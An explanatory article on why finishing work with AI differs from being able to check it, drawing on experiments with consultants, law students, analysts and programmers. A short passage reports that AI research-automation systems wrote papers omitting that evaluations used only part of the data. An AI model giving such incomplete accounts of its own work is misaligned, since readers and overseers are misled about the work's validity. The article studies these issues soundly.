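# Finishing a task with AI versus being able to check it: how experiments on professional work tell the two apart

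## What is the difference between finishing a task with AI and being able to check it?

People in many occupations now hand part of their work to AI chatbots that draft text and AI agents that write and run code until they have a finished analysis or document. This lets people deliver work they could not have produced alone, including work they cannot check. Researchers who study AI-assisted work therefore measure separately whether people produce the work and whether they can tell if it is correct.

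Suppose a retail chain asks an analyst to forecast weekly sales. The analyst gives an AI agent three years of weekly figures and asks for a model and a test of its accuracy. The agent's code fits the model to all 156 weeks, then tests it on the last 26 of them. The report has charts, a clear account of the method and an average error of 3 per cent. The analyst reads it and sends it to the head of sales. If the code had kept the last 26 weeks out of the fitting, the average error would have been 11 per cent.

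The 3 per cent figure is a poor guide to next quarter because the model was tested on sales data that had also been used to build it. This mistake is usually called data leakage, and *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, warns that it produces over-optimistic results. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers trained models to find security flaws in code and mixed growing shares of the test data into the training data. The models' scores rose almost in a straight line as the leaked share grew. A leak of 20 per cent added 0.08 to 0.11 to the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

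Trained people make this mistake too. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered 20 papers from 17 fields that reported errors in machine-learning research. The errors affected 329 papers, and leakage came up in every field. AI systems can also leave such problems out of the papers they write. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that carry out and write up research, and found papers that didn't mention that the evaluation had used only part of the data, or newly generated data. One system, The AI Scientist v2, showed none of the kinds of leakage the researchers had defined beforehand.

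Four terms describe the analyst's case. *Task completion* means that the person produced the required work and handed it in, whether or not it is correct, and the analyst did that. *Output validity* means that the work is correct and supports its claims. The forecast is not valid, because its test does not support an error of 3 per cent. *Validation capability* is a person's ability to tell correct from incorrect output of a stated kind, under stated conditions. It is still unclear whether the analyst has it. *Checking behaviour* is what a person does to check output. The analyst read the report once, and could also have opened the code or asked a colleague.

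The definition of validation capability includes conditions because a person's ability to find errors can vary with the material they see, the time they have and the type of error. An analyst may spot the overlap when given the code and an hour to check it, yet miss it on a slide that shows a single number. The same analyst may be good at finding wrong formulas and very bad at finding leaks.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a data-science task and a coding agent. They graded each notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) separately for completeness, based on whether it had the four required parts, and for validity, which included whether the model was free of leakage. One participant, a designer, did not find the task very hard to complete, but added, "To complete the task well is a different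 question entirely."

A person can also check a lot of work without being able to judge it. Another designer in that study said she could not "really pick out issues" in the agent's work but would keep reading, and her notebook earned 38 per cent of the available marks for validity. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 per cent of the university students surveyed endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in evaluating its accuracy. Both results are self-reported.

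Still, people who check more tend to be better at judging whether claims are true. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a questionnaire that Lau and colleagues developed in six studies with 1,341 people. Higher scorers checked more often and in more ways, and they judged the truth of claims more accurately. An employer who sees someone checking therefore has some reason to trust that person's ability, though not much in any single case. A capable person may also choose not to check.

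### Four combinations, and two that look alike

Validity describes the work, and capability describes the person. The table shows how they can combine in the analyst's case, with capability simplified to a yes or no.

| | The author could have told a valid forecast from an invalid one | The author could not have told |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecast is valid** | The agent kept the test weeks apart. The analyst would have noticed if it had not. | The agent kept the test weeks apart. The analyst would have sent the forecast either way. |
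| **The forecast is invalid** | The analyst knows what a leak looks like but did not open the code, or overlooked the leak this time. | The analyst could have read every line and still have sent the forecast. |

Suppose the two analysts with valid forecasts send identical files. However carefully a manager or a panel of experts grades the files, both analysts will get the same result. The analysts differ in what they would have done with a leaky forecast, but neither received one. An experimenter can give them one, for instance by putting a known error, called a planted error, into the output.

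*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes the same difficulty in university mathematics. Examiners there have long taken correct working as a sign of understanding, because working is easier to mark. Once a student can use AI, the work that the examiner sees combines the student's competence with the AI's assistance, so the examiner needs further evidence to infer that the student understands it. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument does not need one because it follows from the same page having two possible sources.

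Similarly, when a leak in the file makes a forecast invalid, a manager can't tell from the leak whether the forecast's author needs a course in statistics or a later deadline.

### The steps of validation

"Being able to check" covers several abilities, and people can have some of them without the rest. The analyst might first suspect a mistake, because a 3 per cent error looks too low for a shop whose sales swing by a fifth from one week to the next. Locating the mistake means finding the line of code that passes all 156 weeks to the fitting step. Explaining it means saying why the overlap makes the reported error too low. Someone may well find the line and see that the same weeks occur twice, but assume this is thorough and harmless.

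Correcting the error takes further knowledge, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. An obvious repair is to leave 26 randomly chosen test weeks out of the fitting, which removes the overlap, but a model fitted to weeks 80 and 82 can still predict week 81 easily. For such data, *REFORMS* cites Bergmeir and Benítez, who found that testing on unbroken blocks of time deals with the dependence between neighbours.

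Then the analyst has to act on the judgement by holding the forecast back or telling the head of sales that the error is nearer 11 per cent. A person can get everything else right and still send the file because the meeting starts in ten minutes. Gan (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Execution and Evaluation* for complaints and retractions (formal withdrawals of published papers). Their number can be low because there are few problems, because people are unlikely or slow to detect them, or because formal action rarely follows.

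What an experiment's score measures depends on which step of checking participants must complete. If they only have to mark a suspicious passage, someone can get full credit for marking the right one for the wrong reason, while a test that requires them to repair the work gives no credit to someone who clearly saw the error but couldn't fix it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model that keeps detection apart from correction. A worker gives a task to an AI system, which gets it right with probability *p*ₐ. If the output is wrong, the worker detects this with probability φ, then redoes the task and succeeds with probability *p*𝓌. For a worker who always delegates, the chance of ending with correct work is

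*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*𝓌

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with *p*ₐ = 0.65 and *p*𝓌 = 0.75. At those values, a worker who detects no errors ends with correct work 65 per cent of the time. Detecting half the errors raises this to 78 per cent, and detecting all of them raises it to 91 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent are errors the worker found but failed to fix.

The model also separates ability from effort. One formula it uses for detection is φ = 1 − e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1, and α is the worker's reliability as a checker. Detection depends only on the product of α and *s*, so a worker with α = 2 who makes half the possible effort detects 63 per cent of errors, the same share as a worker with α = 1 who makes the full effort. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show which worker is the better judge. The model leaves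 out false alarms, where a worker mistakes correct output for wrong output, although these matter a great deal in practice.

### Execution and evaluation in job descriptions

Labour economists make a similar distinction. Gan divides work into execution, which produces a first version of something, and evaluation, which judges whether that version is correct and fit for use. With the sales forecast, building it is execution and deciding whether to believe its error figure is evaluation. These categories describe the work, though they are easy to mistake for a measure of people's ability.

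To measure how much execution and evaluation a job contains, Gan used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes jobs in short task statements. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all 19,265 statements from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution) without being given the occupation each came from. In the worked examples for the scoring, entering patients' details into a record system gets 95 and a complex, non-standard heart operation gets 90. Inspecting welds against a specification gets 12, and deciding which grant proposals to fund gets 5. The scale measures the type of work rather than its difficulty, so surgery counts as execution although it is hard, and inspection counts as evaluation even when it is routine.

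Gan then averaged the scores within each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Insurance underwriters score 0.30, accountants and auditors 0.43, and mathematicians 0.73. The mean for 400 white-collar occupations is 0.62, so on this measure their job descriptions lean towards producing things.

It is less clear how far to trust the individual scores. Four people scored a random sample of 200 statements under the same definitions, and the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average. But the four disagreed widely, with any two differing by an average of 23.8 points on a statement, so Gan treats the model's scores as close to the middle of human opinion, not as the truth about each task. The averages for whole occupations are probably steadier because each pools roughly two dozen statements, but Gan inferred this and did not measure it.

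Even perfect scores would describe only the content of jobs. They wouldn't show whether a particular underwriter, whose job is largely judging, judges well, or whether an analyst whose job description lists only producing forecasts is also excellent at spotting leaks. Evaluation also includes work that AI can do. When Gan had the same statements scored for whether a current AI system could do the tasks they describe, checking finished work for spelling, grammar and format got 90 out of 100. Gan proposes that people learn to evaluate by executing, so automating junior tasks would leave fewer good judges years later, but acknowledges that the paper's data cannot test this.

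### Who answers for the work

If the head of sales orders stock based on the forecast and a tenth of it stays on the shelves, the analyst has to explain why. Huang and colleagues write that a worker can delegate the execution of a task while a human remains responsible for it. Some of the professionals Ma and colleagues observed shared this view. One said he would not leave a poorly defined task to the AI in a single prompt if he had to present the result to leadership and be responsible for it, because he would not understand what the AI had done.

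AI makes this problem worse because it lets people take on work outside their training. In *Work at the Frontier*, a report from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight groups of occupations. They found that 16.8 per cent of the messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Most of the rest concerned generic tasks, such as writing emails. Among messages about occupation-specific work, 43.5 per cent concerned another occupation's tasks. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance. Among users with a typical volume of messages, the share of cross-occupation work was 18.9 per cent in the smallest workspaces and 16.3 per cent in the largest. This may be because small firms have no specialist to ask, in which case they may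 also have none to review the result.

Software developers give similar accounts. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9 per cent of their responses described work that AI had made feasible. That figure includes projects they had the skill to do but had never thought worth the time, so it overstates how often they went beyond their own knowledge.

OpenAI's figures have similar limits. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) pointed out that they cannot separate new work from responsibilities people already had. Chin and Richmond also did not observe how good the output was, whether a specialist reviewed it, or whether the user could have done the task alone. They suggest workers may need training to evaluate AI-assisted work outside their expertise.

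Researchers have to show people AI output and record their judgements to find out whether they can already check it. To find out what the AI itself changes, researchers use randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to work with the AI or to a control group that works without it. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike in skill and motivation, so the AI is the likely cause of any large difference between their results. Ma and colleagues had no control group, so their study can describe how 20 people worked with an agent but not how the same people would have worked without one.

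## Why does the quality of the finished work not show whether its author could check it?

In many randomised experiments on AI at work, researchers grade what the participants hand in. If the participants who had the AI hand in better work, the AI improved the work. That doesn't show that they caught the AI's mistakes, because, like the two analysts with valid forecasts, they may have received output with no mistakes in it.

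The model that Huang and colleagues built covers both possibilities. In its full form, the worker delegates the task with probability *d* and otherwise does it by hand. The chance of ending with correct work is then

(1 − *d*) × *p*𝓌 + *d* × *p*ₐ + *d* × (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ(*s*) × *p*𝓌

As before, *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *p*𝓌 is the chance that the worker does, and φ(*s*) is the chance that the worker detects an AI error with checking effort *s*. The chance of detection is zero without effort, and each extra unit of effort raises it by less than the one before.

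The three parts of the sum stand for a worker who succeeds by hand, an AI that succeeds, and a worker who notices the AI's failure and redoes the task correctly. A manager who grades the finished work sees the sum but not how much each part contributed to it.

Workers who differ in how well they can check an AI's work can still produce correct work equally often. Suppose the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. A worker who always delegates to it, detects 80 per cent of its errors and correctly redoes 75 per cent of the tasks where they detect one will end with correct work 86 per cent of the time. So will a worker who detects every error but correctly redoes only 60 per cent of those tasks, and so will someone who never uses the AI and is right 86 per cent of the time by hand.

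### Why a sensible worker may check very little

Huang and colleagues assume that workers weigh the value of correct work against the cost of producing it. For a worker who delegates, the net gain from checking is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*𝓌 − *C*𝓌] × φ(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

Here *b* is the worker's gain if the work is right, *ℓ* is the worker's loss if it is wrong, *C*𝓌 is the cost of doing the task by hand, and *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of checking. *C*𝓌 appears because a worker who finds an error has to do the task after all. The AI's error rate, 1 − *p*ₐ, multiplies the whole benefit of checking but not its cost, because the worker has to check every time but gains only when there is an error to find.

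Huang and colleagues illustrate how strong this effect can be by setting *b* at 8, *ℓ* at 6 and the cost of full checking effort at 1. They use the detection formula φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α is again the worker's reliability as a checker. Suppose a worker has an α of 0.5 and a cost of 2.5 for doing the task by hand. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, this worker does best to put about two-thirds of full effort into checking, which detects 40 per cent of the errors. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the worker does best not to check at all.

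The worker's ability is the same in both cases. Detection falls from 40 per cent to zero, yet the share of correct work rises from 76 to 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the finished work would conclude that things had improved, which is true only of the work itself.

In the same illustration, the employer would still prefer some checking, because correct work matters almost twice as much to the employer as to the worker, and the employer bears only 30 per cent of the worker's costs.

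Small differences in ability can also change behaviour abruptly. In the model, a worker's payoff changes linearly with *d*, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. Workers therefore do everything by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. A slight change in α can move a worker from one of these to another.

A faster worker, for whom doing the task by hand costs 1.25, might have access to the AI that is right 65 per cent of the time. If α is just below 0.25, this worker does everything by hand and is right 75 per cent of the time. If α is just above 0.25, the worker delegates everything, puts in a little over half the possible checking effort, catches about a fifth of the errors and is right 71 per cent of the time. The slightly better checker hands in worse work, so ranking the two by their output would put the worse checker first.

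Better AI can have a similar effect. If this faster worker has an α of 0.1 and the AI's accuracy improves from 65 to 70 per cent, the worker stops doing the task by hand and delegates it without checking. The share of work that is correct then falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

These sudden jumps depend partly on the assumptions. When Huang and colleagues added to the model a penalty that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegated only part of their work and the change became gradual, but quality could still fall. The model shows that a sensible person may check very little, but experiments are needed to find out whether lack of effort explains why people miss errors in practice.

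### Better AI makes grades less informative

The last column of the table compares two kinds of worker who differ only in how well they check. Both always delegate and redo a task correctly 75 per cent of the time, but one kind detects none of the AI's errors and the other detects 80 per cent. The column shows how many people of each kind an experimenter would need, with one finished task each, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

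| The AI is right | Correct work, no errors detected | Correct work, 80% of errors detected | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 65% | 86% | about 62 |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 96% | about 280 |
| 99% of the time | 99% | 99.6% | about 3,000 |

The gap between the workers shrinks in proportion to the AI's error rate, because checking can improve the work only when the AI has made an error. These figures are also optimistic, since few real comparisons are between a good checker and someone who detects no errors. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, an experimenter would need about 1,500 people in each group to distinguish those who detect 80 per cent of errors from those who detect 50 per cent.

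If the experimenter instead gave everyone output with a known error and recorded who noticed it, fewer than ten people per group would be enough to tell apart the two workers in the table.

Huang and colleagues also infer the detection rate from finished work, using data on chest X-rays. They had 38 cases for one clinician and counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7 per cent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 per cent and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5 per cent. From these shares, the formula gives a detection rate of 9.3 per cent.

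The AI alone diagnosed 14 cases correctly and the clinician with the AI diagnosed 15, so the estimate rests on a difference of one case. One more correct diagnosis by the clinician with the AI would have doubled it. The calculation can therefore only illustrate how to connect the model to data, which is how Huang and colleagues present it.

That one extra case is also a net figure. The clinician may have corrected one of the AI's wrong diagnoses, or corrected five and wrongly rejected four correct ones. The formula leaves out these false alarms because it counts every correct AI output as a success.

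A worker who could not tell good AI output from bad might reject 80 per cent of it at random and redo the rejected work correctly 75 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 65 per cent of the time, this worker would end with correct work 73 per cent of the time and do better than a colleague who never checked. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, the same habit would give 78 per cent, and the colleague would do better. Direct tests of checking therefore count false alarms (correct output rejected) as well as hits (wrong output rejected).

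### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

Researchers can learn more from finished work by choosing a task on which the AI is likely to fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, did this in a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The model was GPT-4, then the strongest available. For 373 of the consultants, the researchers and the firm built a business case and tested it beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle with it. A mistake the AI makes on such a task, without being told to make one, is an elicited failure.

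The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. Only one brand was correct, and details in the interviews changed which one it was, although the spreadsheet looked complete. Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some videos and documents on how to use it well.

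| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants had good reason to try, because the firm commended the top 20 per cent to their supervisors and the bottom 5 per cent lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus. Even so, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average. Because consultants were assigned to groups at random, some of those with GPT-4 must have recommended the wrong brand when they would have found the right one without it. The guidance may have made matters worse, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

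These results may well reflect a failure to check, but they don't show how good the consultants were at checking. If we assume for simplicity that GPT-4 always named the wrong brand, the 70.6 per cent in the group without guidance fits two explanations equally well. All the consultants may have delegated the analysis and detected the error 84 per cent of the time, or 16 per cent may have delegated it and noticed nothing while the rest did their own analysis. Across the whole experiment, 97.6 per cent of consultants with access used GPT-4 at least once, but some may have used it only to polish a paragraph. The shorter times don't distinguish between these explanations either, because GPT-4 also speeds up the writing.

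In the group without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants solved the case, but nobody asked them to judge a flawed solution, so their result doesn't show whether they could check one. The experiment also had no version of the case that GPT-4 got right, so a consultant who distrusted everything it wrote would have looked like an excellent checker. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that using a single task of this kind is a limitation.

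The other 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 smaller tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with access to it completed 91 to 93 per cent of the tasks, against 82 per cent without it, and graders rated their answers at least 30 per cent higher. Consultants were randomly assigned to the shoe or the brand case, so the two groups were equally able on average. Their work was better with GPT-4 on the shoe and worse on the brand case because GPT-4 was better suited to the shoe tasks. The paper notes that any given task can become one that AI can do when a new model is released. If a new model could do the brand case, the consultants with AI would probably score higher without having become any better at checking.

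People who judge work by reading it can be misled by how well it is written. Graders who did not know the correct brand gave each recommendation a coherence score for how clear and persuasive it was. GPT-4 raised these scores even when the recommendation was wrong. On the paper's adjusted estimates, wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored around 7 out of 10, while correct answers written without it averaged 6, so a chief executive comparing the two might easily prefer the wrong one. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong.

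### Invented material in legal work

Trials with law students show that grades can depend on the tool a student uses. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and not on every task.

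*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The students did six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, with one of these tools or with no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), written when the trial was still a working paper, reported 127 students from two law schools. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports 137 for the published version.

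LawNext reported that both tools substantially improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. In the published version, productivity rose on five of the six, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130 per cent. The two trials had different students and different assignments, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the better grades are more likely to be due to newer tools than to law students getting better at checking AI.

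This trial also tested for hallucinations, the invented cases and facts that language models sometimes produce. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports some in the work of students who used o1-preview. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many as students who used no AI.

An invented case in a finished memo is better evidence than a grade of how well the student checked the work. If the AI made the case up, the student had a chance to remove it and didn't. But the number of invented cases left in the memos also depends on how many the AI produced, so it doesn't show what share the students caught. Suppose one tool invents ten cases and the students remove eight, while another invents two and the students remove none. Both sets of memos contain two invented cases, although only the first group caught any. The good result for Vincent AI may therefore mean only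 that it invented few cases.

A student who leaves an invented case in a memo may still have been able to spot it. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a few minutes and little legal skill, so the student may just have been in a hurry. A flawed legal argument built on real cases is much harder to notice, and a count of invented material would not include it.

Grading finished work suits the trial's purpose. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz writes that what matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't. That is a sensible question for a law firm deciding whether to buy a tool. A firm that wants to know whether its junior lawyers can review AI drafts on their own needs other evidence.

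### Corrections that lowered the grade

A small class experiment at ESCP Business School in Berlin recorded what the AI produced before people worked on it. In *Human, AI, or both?*, Khajehpour and Pina (2026) had 11 groups of management students prepare slides on the economies of two countries, with charts of growth, unemployment, inflation, exchange rates and risk. Each group first made the slides by hand, then gave the same instructions to ChatGPT, using GPT-5 with Deep Research. Some members of each group then wrote an evaluation of the AI's slides, while the others corrected them.

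The average grades were 81 out of 100 for the slides made by hand, 85 for the AI's slides and 84 for the corrected ones. The corrections made almost no difference on average, but their effect varied widely between groups. They raised the grade in three groups, by 10, 20 and 40 points, left it unchanged in three, and lowered it in five, by 10 or 20 points each. In total, the students gained 70 points and lost 80. Khajehpour and Pina write that human correction made the work worse in at least one case, though their own table shows lower grades in five.

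The largest gains came where the AI had done worst. Two of its slide decks got 50 points, and the corrected versions got 70 and 90. Five of its decks got full marks, and the students' changes lowered the grades of three of them. We would expect this pattern if students fixed some real errors but also changed things that were right. But decks with full marks could not improve, and the paper mentions no blind or repeated marking, so some of the 10-point changes may be noise.

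Time spent on corrections was a poor predictor of the change in grade. Three groups each spent 60 minutes, summed across members, and their grades changed by +40, +20 and −20.

Khajehpour and Pina conclude that evaluating AI output is the central skill in their task, which seems plausible, but they did not measure that skill. They collected the students' evaluations of the AI's slides but reported no scores for them. Different students judged and corrected the slides, so a bad correction could follow a good evaluation. Every group had also already done the assignment by hand, which gave it a comparison that people who go straight to the AI don't have. With 11 groups from one programme, one assignment and no peer review, the experiment can show that an average may hide gains and losses, but not how often students mistake good output for bad.

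Group 7 had to chart exchange rates, and the AI correctly plotted their levels. The students had plotted percentage changes in their own slides, so they judged the AI's version to be wrong. The AI's deck scored 90 points before the corrections, and the group's deck scored the same after them.

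## What does a test without AI show after people have worked with it?

Finished work combines what the AI did with what the person did. To find out what the person can do alone, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks, and then ask everyone the same questions with no AI allowed.

In the sales forecast example, an experimenter could give an AI agent to 50 of 100 analysts, have all 100 build a forecast, and then ask each of them why a model must be tested on weeks it was not trained on.

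Comparing the test scores of people who worked with AI and people who didn't shows how access to AI changed what people can do alone, but equal scores don't mean that either group can do the task well. If analysts who used an AI agent and analysts who didn't both average 40 per cent on a test of judging forecasts, the agent did no measurable harm, but most of the analysts may still be unable to judge a forecast. The result also depends on what the control group did instead, because people who struggle with a problem for an hour may learn a lot from it.

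Performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, notes that conditions that improve performance at the time can weaken what people retain, and vice versa. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI but had no reliable advantage once it was gone. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). After playing alone, people who had used the AI still rated their own success higher than the control group rated theirs.

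### Consultants who did data science with GPT-4

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a large test of this kind at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in spring 2024, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They invited all the firm's consultants and randomly assigned 986 of them to work with or without ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. The participants were generalists, and more than 60 per cent had never written code or knew only the basics.

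The ChatGPT group had 15 to 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT for technical problems. The control group had similar training in using Google and programming forums such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant then did two of three tasks, chosen at random, with 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they wrote Python code to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the top five customers. In the statistics task, they judged and interpreted analyses, some of them flawed. In the prediction task, they used past football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

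BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with OpenAI researchers so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. The benchmark was the average score of 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group fell short of that benchmark, in percentage points.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
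| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

Without statistical adjustments, the gain on the prediction task is 18 points, which is the figure Wiles and colleagues use in their summary.

The coding score is the share of ten steps that a consultant got right, so a consultant could score well and still get the final answer wrong. The researchers had planned to count only fully correct answers, but nobody in the control group produced one, and only five of the 167 people who submitted code written with ChatGPT did. The ChatGPT group came close to the data scientists on the steps, but nearly everyone in the ChatGPT group handed in a wrong list of customers.

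Only 487 of the 986 consultants submitted work for both tasks. Most of the others never started. Among those who started, 87 per cent of the ChatGPT group finished both tasks, against 83 per cent of the control group. If the control consultants who gave up were the weaker ones, the comparison understates the gains, because the remaining controls were unusually good. Wiles and colleagues calculated how much uneven dropout could have changed the results. This put the gain at 47 to 56 points for coding, 19 to 20 for statistics and 16 to 20 for prediction. The gains therefore look secure for consultants who volunteer for up to three hours of unfamiliar work and complete it.

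### Flawed analyses, with ChatGPT at hand

The statistics task comes closest to checking AI output. The consultants received a flawed plan, of the kind an AI might write, for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. They had to work out which steps the analysis needed. They also interpreted plots of a model's errors, answered questions on classifying data points, and used probabilities to choose a route after a delivery truck went missing. BCG's own article on the experiment describes the task as validating and correcting statistical output from ChatGPT.

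The ChatGPT group, however, could use ChatGPT to look for flaws. Participants were told not to paste in the questions or images, but they could still describe the problem in their own words. A consultant who wrote down a flaw that ChatGPT had pointed out scored as well as one who had found it alone. The 20-point gain therefore shows how much better consultants checked work with ChatGPT's help. That is useful to a firm whose reviewers will also have AI, but it doesn't show what those reviewers would catch without it.

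ChatGPT also made differences in coding experience harder to see in the scores. In the control group, consultants who could code scored 24 points higher on this task than those who had never coded. With ChatGPT, the difference was about 8 points.

Consultants who had overrated GPT-4 before the experiment gained about 16 points from using it on this task, while the others gained 25. This difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The consultants who overrated GPT-4 may have checked its suggestions less carefully.

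The score has two other weaknesses as a measure of checking. First, it combines finding flaws with reading plots and calculating probabilities, so the gain in finding flaws could be larger or smaller than 20 points. Second, GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, and it is closely related to the model the consultants used. A data scientist validated the grading, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that GPT-4 had helped to write.

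The control group, which could search the web, judged the flawed plan without AI, but its members had not worked with ChatGPT beforehand. At the end, Wiles and colleagues gave both groups a short quiz. To find out how working with ChatGPT affects unaided checking, they would have had to give both groups another flawed analysis instead and take ChatGPT away.

### Five questions without ChatGPT

The quiz had one question on Python, one on probability and three on machine learning. The Python question asked how to filter rows of data. In the control group, 35 per cent got it right, and the ChatGPT group did equally well. The probability question asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, and 91 per cent of the control group got it right, which left little room for the ChatGPT group to do better. The ChatGPT group scored 5 points higher than the control group on one machine-learning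 question, the same on another and 8 points lower on the third. Neither difference was significant at the 5 per cent level.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants' new abilities depended on having ChatGPT. The quiz results support this, but they don't show that ChatGPT prevented learning. BCG reports that consultants who had done the coding task scored no better on the quiz than those who had not, so there may have been little learning for ChatGPT to prevent. The consultants had 90 minutes per task and did not know that a quiz was coming. The quiz was also a crude measure, with five questions on three topics. On the Python question, the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 8 points in either direction.

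The researchers also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven other problems. It could usually solve three of them, including a crossword, and almost never the other four, which included choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. On average, the control group gave GPT-4 a 74 per cent chance of solving the problems it could usually solve and 70 per cent for the others. The group that had done two tasks with ChatGPT gave it 77 per cent for both. Using ChatGPT had made the consultants more confident in GPT-4 and removed their slight ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

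Predicting whether an AI will succeed is different from checking its answer. Someone who expects GPT-4 to be good at noughts and crosses may still notice when it makes a terrible move. But expecting a right answer can make someone less likely to check.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

The final test played a much larger role in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. After a short warm-up, the programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. The second was to retrieve records and deal with any that were missing.

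All the programmers had instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It included questions on finding and explaining faults in code, working out what a piece of code does, and understanding the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise code written by AI. They left out writing code, where small syntax errors would have cost points.

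Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time. But those who had used the assistant scored lower on the quiz, averaging 50 per cent against 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 per cent. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 27 percentage points.

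The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that people without AI got more practice fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. People learned about Trio itself by fixing some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation but never waits for it to run, and a programmer has to understand Trio's main idea to fix that.

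Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
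| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The AI users averaged 50 per cent overall, but the 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent and the other 12 averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those without AI. The people who kept asking the AI to check their code scored lowest and learned little about judging it themselves.

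These differences don't show that one way of using AI teaches people more than another. The programmers chose how to use it, and those who already understood similar libraries may have found it easier to ask about concepts. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from only two people.

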